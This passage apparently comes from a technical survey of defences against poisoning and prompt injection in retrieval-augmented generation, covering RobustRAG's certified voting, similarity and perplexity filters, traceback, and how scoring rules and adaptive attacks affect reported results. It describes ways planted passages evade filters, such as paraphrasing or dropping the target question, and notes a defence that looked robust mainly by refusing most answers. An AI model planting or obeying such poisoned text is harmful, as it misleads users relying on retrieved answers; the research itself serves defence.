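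| InstructRAG | Written explanation | A longer response | Text only, or weights for fine-tuning | The explanation |
| CK-PLUG | Tokens where confidence falls | A second prediction for each token | Token probabilities | The value of α |
| Intent-Guided Decoding | The whole answer, then each token | Four more predictions for each token, plus drafts | Token probabilities | The mode |
| TRACE | Parameters, during training | None | Weights | Any reasoning the model writes |
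| TCR | Trained signals in the input | Three scores | Weights | The three scores |

Astute RAG gives the most useful record. An employee who sees that ten days of carry-over is a common allowance in the model's memory, but that the handbook gives five, can tell that the handbook's figure is the one to use. CK-PLUG and Intent-Guided Decoding could log every adjustment, but most users would learn little from a list of changed probabilities.

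TRACE can also produce a readable reason for its choice. In one example, the model wrote that the retrieved text was wrong about a man's citizenship and then answered from memory. But the training doesn't require the stated reason to be the real one.

A language-model judge approved 95.0% of Astute RAG's confidence scores, but it checked only whether each score suited the evidence in the groups. Five planted pages that agree with one another would justify a high score by that standard, even if they were wrong.

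### When documents become parameters

"Parametric RAG" sounds like another way to rely on the model's own knowledge, but it does nearly the opposite. It writes the retrieved documents into the model's parameters. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examine a version that trains a separate adapter for each document, a small set of weights that software can add to the model and remove again. The model first rewrites the document and makes up three questions and answers about it, and the adapter learns from these. When a user asks a question, the retriever selects documents as usual, but the software adds their adapters to the model instead of pasting their text into the prompt:

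$$\theta' = \theta + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta\theta_i$$

Here θ stands for the model's original parameters and $\Delta\theta_i$ for the adapter of document *i*.

Adapters preserve much less detail than text. On questions about news from 2025, which the models had not seen in training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 15.8% without documents, 20.3% with adapters, 69.8% with text and 77.2% with both. Adapters also take up a lot of space. An adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 6.73 megabytes, so storing one for each of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the original RAG system would take about 141 terabytes.

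False documents get into the parameters in the same way as true ones. When Tang and colleagues trained adapters on ConFiQA's altered passages, the models gave the false answers significantly more often than they did without documents, though less often than when given the text. They gave the most false answers with both the adapters and the text. The researchers count this as an improvement because they wanted the models to follow the documents. They did not test a deliberate attack, but an attacker who planted such a passage would want the same result.

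Defences that compare documents with memory could then fail without warning. If the software has already added the adapter for a page about Sydney, the model may answer Sydney even with no retrieved text in its prompt, and Astute RAG or CK-PLUG would treat this answer as the model's own knowledge. The operator would have to remove the adapters before testing what the model answers from memory. Deleting the poisoned page would not be enough if its adapter remained in use. Any filter for false claims or hidden instructions would need to check the page before training, because afterwards the prompt does not contain the page's text.

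## Comparing passages with one another

A system can also compare retrieved passages with one another, without relying on what the model learned in training. If seven web pages name Canberra as Australia's capital and one names Sydney, a program can detect the disagreement from the pages alone. This is useful for facts too new for the model to have learned, such as the winner of the 2026 World Cup. But the retriever has to find several passages that answer the question, and for the holiday question the handbook assistant usually has only one.

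### One answer from each passage

An ordinary RAG system puts every passage into the same prompt, where one planted passage can change how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which is designed to prevent this. The model answers the question once from each passage or small group of neighbouring passages, and replies "I don't know" if the text contains nothing relevant. A program then combines the answers.

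A planted passage can change only the answer from its own group, whatever it contains. This limits hidden commands as well as false claims, because an order to disregard all other sources never reaches the prompts that contain those sources. An assistant with tools would still need to disable those tools during these separate calls, because otherwise the model could obey a command to send a file before the program had combined the answers.

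### What a vote can guarantee

The simplest way to combine answers is a vote, which works for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, and the model answers Canberra based on seven of them, Sydney based on one, and "I don't know" based on two, so Canberra leads Sydney by six votes.

An attacker does the most damage by corrupting a passage that supported Canberra. This takes one vote from Canberra and can give one to Sydney, so the lead falls by two. Corrupting a passage that had produced "I don't know" lowers it by only one. If *L* is the original lead and the attacker corrupts *k′* passages, the new lead *L′* satisfies

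$$L' \ge L - 2k'$$

The winner therefore cannot change if *L* is greater than 2*k′*. In the example, any two corrupted passages, even ones written by an adaptive attacker, leave Canberra ahead by at least 5 to 3, but three can force a 4 to 4 tie. When the winning answer is also correct, this provable guarantee is called certified robustness.

Xiang and colleagues mostly consider a weaker attacker, who can add passages but not edit existing ones. The added passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, so the defender knows which genuine passages will remain. The winner is then safe if its lead among the remaining passages is greater than *k′*. Suppose the three lowest-ranked passages are the two that produced "I don't know" and one that supported Canberra. Three planted passages would replace them, and Canberra would still win 6 to 4.

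The first rule also works in reverse. An operator who sees a lead of more than 2*k′* and is confident that at most *k′* of the passages are corrupt can conclude that the same answer would have won without the attack. The answer may still be false, since the genuine passages may all repeat the same mistake.

### Combining answers written in free text

A vote is harder to count when one answer is "Canberra" and another is "The capital is Canberra". RobustRAG has two ways around this.

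In keyword aggregation, a program extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count. The program keeps the words whose count is at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The model then answers the question again from an alphabetical list of the remaining words, without seeing any passages.

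In the example, *n* is 8 and μ is 1.6, so a word must appear in at least two answers to be listed, which keeps "Canberra" and removes "Sydney". If an attacker corrupts one of the passages that supported Canberra, "Sydney" appears twice and is listed too. The list doesn't include the counts, so the model has to choose between the two words without knowing that six answers said Canberra and two said Sydney. The threshold also gives little protection when few passages answer the question. If *n* is 5 or less, μ is at most 1, and a word from a single planted passage reaches the list.

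To certify an answer, a second program works out which words an attacker could add to the list or keep off it. It runs the model on every possible list and certifies the question only if all the resulting answers are correct. If the attacker controls more than 15 words, there are too many lists to try, and the program counts the question as unprotected.

Decoding aggregation combines the model's predictions while it writes. For each token, the model makes one prediction per passage, and the program adds up the probabilities. If $P(t)$ is the total for token *t*, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two tokens with the highest totals, the system writes

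$$t^* = \begin{cases} t_1 & \text{if } P(t_1) - P(t_2) > \eta \\ t_{mem} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t_{mem}$ is the token that the model would choose with no passages at all. Each passage contributes a probability between 0 and 1, so *k′* planted passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most *k′*. The attacker cannot change the token if the genuine passages give it a lead greater than η + *k′*.

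This method can also fall back on the model's parametric knowledge. If η is at least *k′*, an attacker can at worst force the system to use the token predicted from that knowledge, but cannot make it write a token the attacker chose. Xiang and colleagues set η to 1 or 4 for short biographies, where the model can often guess the next word from the sentence so far, and to 0 for short answers. They tested GPT-3.5 only with keywords because this method needs token probabilities.

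### How much of RobustRAG's accuracy is certified

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly under any attack within the stated limit. Xiang and colleagues measured it on 100 questions from each dataset, with ten web pages from Google Search per question and one planted passage. Across three models, it was 69 to 71% on multiple-choice questions about current events from RealtimeQA, 31 to 38% on the open-ended version of that dataset, and 26 to 37% on Natural Questions.

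The table gives the results for Mistral 7B, using a vote for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the others.

| Questions | No documents | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified, one passage added | Certified, one passage edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 9% | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, open | 8% | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Natural Questions | 30% | 61% | 26% | 20% |

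An answer given from memory cannot be changed by any number of planted passages, because the model never sees them. The accuracy in the first column is therefore also guaranteed, and on Natural Questions it is higher than the accuracy RobustRAG guarantees. An operator who cared only about the worst case would do better to discard the documents on that dataset, although this would halve accuracy when there was no attack. RobustRAG's guarantee is far more useful on current events, where Mistral knew almost nothing.

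The certified figures are also pessimistic, because they allow for attacks that nobody may ever find. In tests with real attacks on the open RealtimeQA questions, one planted passage cut the accuracy of ordinary RAG with Mistral to 16% when it contained a false claim and to 5% when it contained a command. With keyword aggregation, accuracy was 72% in both cases.

The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages. Certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was above 50% with three planted passages out of ten, but on the open-ended questions it was zero with five. Putting three passages in each group restored the 7 points of ordinary accuracy that Mistral had lost on RealtimeQA with decoding aggregation, but it left only four groups and lowered certified accuracy. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary RAG.

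### Choosing a consistent set of passages

Some defences look for a set of consistent passages instead of counting answers. ReliabilityRAG, which several of RobustRAG's designers helped to develop, looks for the largest set in which no two passages contradict each other. Keeping the Sydney page would mean giving up all seven Canberra pages, so the method drops the Sydney page. It gives more weight to passages that the search engine ranked higher, and it also has a proof of robustness against a limited number of corrupted passages. Xiang and colleagues left ranking out of RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate it. Which choice is better depends on how hard the search engine's ranking is to manipulate.

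Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare embeddings instead of answers. Their system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible subsets of three. It finds the subset that lies closest to most of the others, then gives the model a weighted average of the embeddings of its three passages. The proof requires clean subsets to be in the majority:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

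Here *K* is the number of passages, *n* is the size of each subset and ε is the number of planted passages. This is much stricter than it looks, because one planted passage spoils every subset that contains it. With eight passages and subsets of three, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20. The proof therefore covers only one planted passage in eight, but a unanimous vote among eight passages would be safe against any three planted passages.

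The certificate also limits only the angle by which an attack can turn the combined embedding, not the change in the answer. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For Vicuna 7B it reached 134 degrees in one test. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit this loose gives almost no guarantee about what the model will write.

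PRA-RAG did better in practice than its proof would suggest. In Tan and colleagues' test with Mistral, it cut PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy from 26% to 62%. RobustRAG had a higher ASR (9%) but also slightly higher accuracy (66%). The differences were larger on HotpotQA, where PRA-RAG had an ASR of 3% and an accuracy of 37%, compared with 24% and 56% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG was also more than four times as fast as RobustRAG.

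### Filters that look for signs of poison

A filter removes suspicious passages, and the model reads the rest together. This usually takes less compute than generating a separate answer for each passage, but it depends on planted text having some recognisable feature.

TrustRAG filters out passages that cluster unusually tightly, then checks the rest against the model's internal knowledge. The second step resembles Astute RAG and has the same weakness when that knowledge doesn't include the answer.

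*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, which also treats close similarity as a warning sign. For questions that need one fact, it sorts the passages into two groups by similarity and finds the five most distinctive words in the whole set. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it treats the larger group as planted, and otherwise the smaller. It uses the size of that group as an estimate of how many passages to remove, starting with those that most often appear in closely matching pairs.

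FilterRAG, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks at each passage alone. A small language model answers the question from the passage, and the program calculates

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{occurrences of words from the question or answer}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

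FilterRAG discards passages with a density of 0.2 or more, where density is the share of a passage's different words that match the question or its answer. Words with similar meanings count as matches. The filter assumes that attackers fill their text with the question and its false answer, but genuine passages that get to the point are also dense. The sentence "Staff may carry over five days of unused holiday" has nine different words, and seven of them match the question "How many days of unused holiday can I carry over?" or its answer. Its density is 0.78, so FilterRAG would discard it if it stood alone in a chunk. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines density with other measurements in a trained classifier and removes fewer genuine passages.

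*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, which retrieves more passages than it needs and then removes suspicious ones. It splits each passage in two and measures the perplexity of each half, which is higher when a language model is worse at predicting the text. If a passage joins a string of odd words to a fluent false claim, one half should have higher perplexity than the other. RAGuard flags a passage if the difference between its halves, the perplexity of either half, or its similarity to the question is unusually high. Cheng and colleagues report that it worked against six attacks, two of them adaptive.

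They also offer a proof, but it provides little assurance. As printed, their formula can never guarantee an accuracy above 6% with ten passages, and the guarantee shrinks towards zero as the filters improve, which suggests a misprint. The proof also multiplies the three filters' miss rates. If each filter missed 30% of planted passages independently, only 2.7% would pass all three. But a fluent passage that passes one perplexity test is likely to pass the other, so the true share could be much higher.

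*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) filters retrieved passages in three layers. The first embeds the 50 retrieved passages again with a different encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes passages whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question. The third has a language model answer the question on its own and removes passages that strongly contradict that answer.

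The table shows results on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack for the four filters with comparable figures. The tests still differ too much to rank the methods.

| Filter | Main signs of poison | ASR without it | ASR with it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Tight clusters, conflict with the model's knowledge | 46% | 3% | Mistral 7B, 20% of passages planted |
| RAGDefender | Passages that closely match one another | 89% | 2% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, four planted passages per genuine one |
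| FilterRAG | Many words from the question and answer | 88% | 3% | GPT-3.5, two planted and two genuine passages |
| TRIS | Outside the main cluster, opens with the question | 67% | 3% | GPT-3.5, five planted texts, 50 passages retrieved |

These excellent results may not carry over to other attacks, because PoisonedRAG is unusually easy to recognise. Its passages all make the same claim and, in the basic form, open with the question. One of TRIS's three layers looks for the repeated question, and it cut the attack success rate from 67% to 4% on its own. Edemacu and colleagues tested FilterRAG only against PoisonedRAG.

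### When planted pages outnumber genuine ones

Voting works only if most of the passages that answer the question are unpoisoned, and often few passages answer it. If two of five passages give the right answer and the other three produce "I don't know", editing one of the two to give a wrong answer ties the vote. If only one handbook page answers the question, one planted page can tie the vote and two can win it.

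Votes also count passages rather than authors. One person can publish six pages, and six websites can copy the same press release. In both cases, the vote counts six passages as independent although they have one source. An operator could limit each author or website to one vote, but only if the system records who owns each document. Even without an attacker, a mistake that several honest sites have copied from one another would win the vote.

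Kim and colleagues tested cases where most of the retrieved passages were planted. With four planted passages per genuine one, GPT-4o gave the answer planted by the PoisonedRAG attack 84% of the time under RobustRAG and 3% of the time under RAGDefender. The result is a warning to operators, but the test is unfair to RobustRAG, whose proof does not cover a planted majority.

RAGDefender does well here because it treats close similarity between passages as a sign that they were planted. On the MS MARCO dataset, the planted passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 to one another, compared with 0.309 for the genuine ones. But in the Natural Questions and MS MARCO tests, only one genuine passage per question contained the answer and the rest were irrelevant, so the tests didn't show what happens when several genuine passages agree. Five news reports that Spain won the World Cup would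 closely resemble one another, and RAGDefender might remove them and keep a page that said something else. The single-fact version also treats one of its two groups as planted in every case, so it removes at least one passage even when there has been no attack. This lowered accuracy by at most 2% in Kim and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, where most of the genuine passages weren't needed to answer the question.

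Voting therefore counts seven similar pages about Canberra as strong evidence, while RAGDefender treats them as suspicious. Neither method can determine from the text alone whether the pages have one author or seven.

### Questions that no single passage answers

Answering from each passage or group of passages separately works only if one of them contains enough to answer the question. For example, the question about the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore was a citizen draws on two pages, one saying that Moore was British and another saying that Charles III is the British king. A model that sees only one of these pages should reply "I don't know", unless it can supply the missing fact from memory. A planted page that gives the whole chain of false facts, as AuthChain's passages do, would then produce the only answer and win with a single vote.

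Larger groups help only when the retriever happens to rank the two necessary pages next to each other. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for later work and suggested splitting them into parts that a single passage can answer. The system could vote first on Moore's citizenship and then on the head of state. An error in the first vote would carry over into the second.

It is unclear from published results how much accuracy RobustRAG loses on these questions. Bin Munir and colleagues measured 5% accuracy on HotpotQA in one test and 53% in a smaller one with the same voting setting, and could not explain the difference. A better threshold raised accuracy in the smaller test to 67%. In Tan and colleagues' test with Mistral and no attack, RobustRAG scored 57%, slightly more than ordinary RAG, perhaps because the model could often supply one of the facts itself.

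Filters also have trouble with these questions, because the genuine passages cover different subjects. TRIS scored 58% on HotpotQA under attack, 16 points below the undefended system with no attack. On Natural Questions the difference was only 2 points. Using all three layers on every HotpotQA question raised the attack success rate from 12% to 31%, because the third layer sometimes removed genuine evidence.

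Kim and colleagues gave RAGDefender a separate method for such questions, which looks for passages unusually similar to all the others. To use this method, an operator would have to know which kind of question the user had asked.

### One fluent passage

Many newer attacks, including CorruptRAG, AuthChain and DenialRAG, plant a single passage, so a filter has no matching copies to find. A language model can write this passage in ordinary prose, so its perplexity may not stand out either. In Kim and colleagues' HotpotQA test with Vicuna 7B, one planted passage still succeeded 20% of the time against RAGDefender.

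The attacker can also avoid copying the question. Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased it in each planted passage and found that, on average, 4.97 of the five passages still reached the top 50 on Natural Questions. The second layer of TRIS then caught almost nothing, and the ASR with the first two layers was 32% instead of 3%. Adding the third layer lowered the ASR to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but took 16 to 19 seconds per question.

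The third layer checks passages against the model's memory, so it helps only with facts the model already knows. In a test on ten questions about events after the model's training, it removed nothing. That is right for genuine news, but it means only the first two layers can catch a forged report of the World Cup final. Those two layers removed all 30 planted passages in the test, but the passages were not paraphrased.

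RAGDefender did better against attackers who tried to disguise a group of passages. When Kim and colleagues planted two passages for every genuine one and disguised them with synonyms, paraphrases or less similar wording, the ASR stayed between 5 and 15%. They acknowledge that planted passages are not guaranteed to cluster and that results can be inconsistent when more than ten passages are retrieved. Bin Munir and colleagues' tests of TRIS were also limited, because they only covered an attacker who knew its general design but not its encoder or thresholds.

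Voting across passages resists a single fluent poisoned passage much better than filtering does, provided that enough genuine passages answer the question, because each passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. PRA-RAG, which also limits the influence of each passage, kept CorruptRAG's attack success rate at or below 6% across six models and three datasets.

Filters can remove groups of similar pages, and voting can limit the influence of a single persuasive page, so Bin Munir and colleagues suggest running TRIS first and then RobustRAG. RobustRAG's guarantee would not automatically cover the combination. An attacker might be able to make the filter remove genuine passages, for example by changing which cluster is the largest, and each lost passage would reduce the right answer's lead in the vote.

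### Finding the planted page afterwards

When a defence fails, the operator can still search for the responsible page. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the passages for that question again and asks a language model whether each one leads to the reported answer, whatever the model believes to be true. It removes the passages that do, retrieves replacements and continues until it has a full set that the model considers harmless. For the holiday question, it could find a page that says "twelve days" even though no model has learned the employer's rule, and it could also find the personnel officer's typing error. But someone has to notice the wrong answer, and employees who trust the assistant may have no reason to check. A malicious user might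 also report the correct answer as wrong and get the genuine page removed, so a person should review each deletion. The method can also remove genuine text without any malicious report. In Tan and colleagues' test with Mistral on Natural Questions, RAGForensics cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 46% to 7%, but without an attack it answered 41% of questions correctly, compared with 61% for ordinary RAG. With Vicuna, accuracy without an attack fell less, from 67% to 60%.

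## What counts as resisting an attack

In papers on RAG, "robust" can mean that a system does not repeat the attacker's claim, that it still gives the right answer, that it declines to answer, or that someone has proved a limit on what corrupted passages can do. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### One question, four scores

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one of the ten retrieved pages is a planted page naming Sydney. The table gives scores for six possible replies.

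| Reply | Contains "Sydney" | Endorses Sydney | Right | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "One page says Sydney, but that is wrong. It is Canberra." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The pages name both Sydney and Canberra, so I cannot tell." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "I don't know." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Melbourne." | No | No | No | No |
| "It was Canberra until last month. Now it is Sydney." | Yes | Yes | No | No |

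Zhurekbay and colleagues use a program that searches replies for the attacker's answer. This method would count four of these replies as successful attacks, including the one that corrects the planted page. *InceptionRAG* (2026) also searches for paraphrases of the attacker's answer, which catches more real successes but can also wrongly count more replies that mention the false answer and reject it. A judge, usually another language model, that checks whether a reply endorses the attacker's answer would count only the two replies that tell the user Sydney is the capital.

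A stricter matching rule can instead miss successful attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains the attacker's value, omits the correct one and is not a refusal. This rule handles the second reply correctly but misses the last one, which is what an attack like CorruptRAG tries to produce. In the paper's tests, the system repeated fabricated notices of rule changes in all 18 answers, and the scoring often marked those answers correct.

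The choice of scoring rule doesn't always matter. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) scored its defence under both rules and found the same pattern.

A single reply can't show that a system is provably robust. If the model read all ten pages in one prompt and gave the second reply, it resisted this page, but a better-written page might still succeed. A guarantee like RobustRAG's covers any corrupted passages within its limit, including ones nobody has written yet. Accuracy under a tested attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

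### Failures that a defence introduces

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, collected four answers to each question: with clean and with poisoned retrieval, and in each case with and without a defence. They used PoisonedRAG's passages, 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and Llama 3 8B. Because the questions were the same each time, they could count the attacks that a defence prevented (*P*) and the new ones that it introduced (*J*). The net reduction is

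$$N = P - J$$

With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, 60 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's string when no defence was used. TrustRAG removed the string from 20 of those answers but introduced it in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. *InceptionRAG* tests each defence only on questions where the attack succeeded without a defence, so its results could not show cases where a defence introduced the string.

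Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed pairs. Sixteen of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the attacker's claim while questioning or rejecting it. The table shows how many of 100 answers counted as successful attacks under each scoring rule, with one planted passage per question.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string | HotpotQA, judge | Natural Questions, string | Natural Questions, judge |
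|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| RobustRAG's keyword method | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

On Natural Questions, the keyword method scores slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching and much worse by the judge's endorsement rule. The string-matching difference is four answers, which is within the margin of error, so the evidence that the ranking reverses is weak. TrustRAG's advantage under the endorsement rule is statistically clear. Telling the model to be cautious made results worse under both rules.

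The judge returned "uncertain" for 9 to 13 of the answers in each of these tests. In a separate audit, it agreed with human labels on endorsement in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict. Dahal and Xiong adapted TrustRAG and RobustRAG to a common set-up, so the figures do not measure how the original systems perform.

The clean answers show another way to misread a result. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG raised the number of answers containing the attacker's string from 17 to 29 even when nobody had planted anything. One possible reason is that its answers are long, with a median of about 170 words in a separate test on clean questions, and a long answer has more chances to mention a wrong name. A researcher who measured only how much poisoning raised the count would calculate

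$$(60 - 17) - (60 - 29) = 12$$

and credit TrustRAG with a 12-point improvement, although the count under attack had not moved.

It is also unclear how many correct answers TrustRAG preserved, because the judge could not decide whether its answers were right for 147 of 200 clean questions from HotpotQA and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions.

### When abstaining looks like resistance

He tested LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves both text and a graph of facts extracted from it, on 150 questions about UK building regulations. Without a defence, five planted passages per question succeeded 22% of the time. One defence withheld answers unless it could confirm that the cited evidence supported them. All configurations with this defence met the study's target for a low attack success rate, but they refused 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost up to 74 points of accuracy on the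 clean corpus.

In He's main tests, the check never found that the evidence contradicted an answer. It only ever failed to confirm one, so the low ASR came from refusing and not from detecting false claims. (Even a refusal can spread the attacker's claim, since the model in *In RAG We Trust?* often repeated altered details while declining to commit.)

Another defence in the same study dropped every document not on an approved list, without measurably reducing clean accuracy in the configuration tested. This would suit a staff handbook, but it would not catch honest mistakes.

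How well detectors that make the system abstain work can also depend heavily on the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong tested one that checks for an unusual gap between the retriever's scores. On HotpotQA, it stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks with one planted passage, but none of 96 with five. Five planted passages filled the prompt, leaving no genuine passages for them to stand out from.

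### Why the attacker must know the defence

Researchers had already learned from work on adversarial examples to distrust fixed attacks. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Attack programs usually find the alteration by following the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output. Some defences obscured the gradient, which made the search fail, but the harmful alterations still existed. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 worked this way, and adaptive attacks got round all seven.

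Testing against an adaptive attacker then became normal, but researchers often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, though no single strategy beat them all. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested against attacks described as adaptive, but many papers had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

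*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because a defence has to withstand every attack within its threat model, while the attacker needs only one that works. The paper also says that critics must keep to that threat model when they try to break a defence. For example, an attack that plants six poisoned passages does not disprove a guarantee that covers only two.

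*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, so any later change to the defence calls for a new attack. It also recommends scoring each item by the attack that does best on it. If three attacks each fool a RAG system on a different 30 of 100 questions, an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 90, although each attack's success rate is only 30%.

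The same has happened with language-model defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Spotlighting and sandwich prompting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of attacks found by an adaptive search.

### A layered defence that depended on one clue

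*TriShieldRAG*, from July 2026, is the clearest case in RAG. Its first layer screens documents before they enter the store, and its second ranks the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem. The third uses models from three companies to answer from the surviving passages. If their answers disagree, the system drops the least trusted passage and tries once more. Against PoisonedRAG's original texts, the system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA.

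The researchers then gave each planted document an ordinary title and left out the target question. With no other changes, all 500 documents passed the first layer. Each original document had scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking, and its whole score came from repeating the question.

The other two layers did not make up for this. With the altered documents, the ASR on Natural Questions was 62% with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, it was 85% with the defence and 86% without it. The second layer had come to rate the planted passages as more trustworthy than the genuine ones, so when the models disagreed, the system could discard the genuine passage and query them again. This attacker used no optimisation, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

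Agreement between the models did not mean that an answer was correct either. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, it averaged 0.94 with no planted passages and 0.96 when all five were planted. In the latter case, 99% of the answers were the attacker's. The models came from different companies but read the same passages, so they made the same mistakes. RobustRAG avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately.

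Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that other defences may also depend on the planted text containing the target question. Of 21 published evaluations, at least eight used planted text that contained the question, and five used text with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share that their version of the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

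They also show why a filter's threshold matters. Their own detector caught every planted medical text until they padded the texts to normal length with shuffled words. After that, it still ranked a planted text as more suspicious than a genuine one about 95% of the time, but it missed 98.6% of the planted texts at its fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more planted texts but also remove more genuine passages. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages the defence removed at the threshold it used.

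### What researchers have and haven't tested

Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 studies published up to April 2026, of which 64 mainly present attacks, 56 defences and 15 evaluations. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by planting something in the corpus. Only four of the defence papers present methods that act at that stage. Two of these methods record where documents come from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the page that caused it.

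The other 52 may still address poisoning, since a filter or a vote can stop a planted page after retrieval. Nineteen of them deal with access control and privacy. The imbalance shows how little work has gone into keeping bad documents out, which is often the simplest option for a company that controls its own files.

Thirty-one attack papers aim at questions the attacker cannot list in advance, or at extracting unknown private records. Only two defence papers address such targets, and both mainly try to prevent leaks of private data. By this count, no defence in the survey was designed mainly to stop false answers across a whole topic, such as those Topic-FlipRAG produces. The labels slightly understate what the defences cover, because RobustRAG is labelled a defence for known questions although it runs the same way on any question. Experts chose the surveyed papers from 552 eligible ones,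 so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Xu and colleagues write that few defences are tested against an attacker who knows about them, and name RobustRAG as an exception. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) is more positive, rating 51% of its 47 records on poisoning, injection and document origins as low concern for adaptive testing. The two surveys chose and judged papers differently, and Tramèr and colleagues' results are a reason not to accept a claim of adaptive testing without checking it.

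The broadest shared test is RAG Security Bench, from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It runs 13 attacks against seven defences on five standard datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks include planting false answers, causing refusals, and causing refusals only when a question contains a trigger phrase. It also covers six more complex RAG designs, multi-turn conversations, systems that retrieve images, and agents.

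The expanded datasets contain more passages that give the right answer. On Natural Questions, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion and to 3% with a large one. The ASR of the rewritten version of CorruptRAG fell more slowly, from 88% to 50% with the medium expansion and to 20% with the large one. On the original dataset, the rewritten version's ASR was 69% against Astute RAG, 62% against InstructRAG, 26% against RobustRAG and 4% against TrustRAG.

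TrustRAG leads, but it also lowers accuracy. One trigger attack, Phantom, failed completely on the undefended system, which answered 99% of the questions in that test correctly. Accuracy fell to 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG, which roughly shows how much each defence reduces accuracy when an attack has no effect. RobustRAG also raised Phantom's ASR from 0 to 14%, probably because Phantom aims to cause refusals and RobustRAG sometimes replies "I don't know" on its own.

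The benchmark makes comparisons fairer, but it tests every defence against the same list of attacks, so a defence that scores well could still fail against an attacker who had studied it. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers in the main tests.

### The least that a test should report

Combining Xu and colleagues' reporting checklist with the problems above gives a fairly short list.

- **All the outcomes.** Each reply is right, endorses the attacker's answer, abstains or is wrong in some other way. These shares add up to 100%, so a defence cannot hide refusals behind a low ASR. Researchers should give them for the same questions with and without the attack, and with and without the defence, and count uncertain judgments separately.
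- **The attacker.** This includes what the attacker knows, how many texts they can plant, how many reach the prompt, and whether those texts repeat the question or have some other giveaway.
- **An adaptive attack** that someone designed after the defence was final, with a description of what they changed to beat it.
- **Genuine passages removed**, for any filter, at the threshold the operator would actually use.
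- **The limits of any proof**, including how many passages it covers and whether the attacker can edit existing ones or only add new ones.
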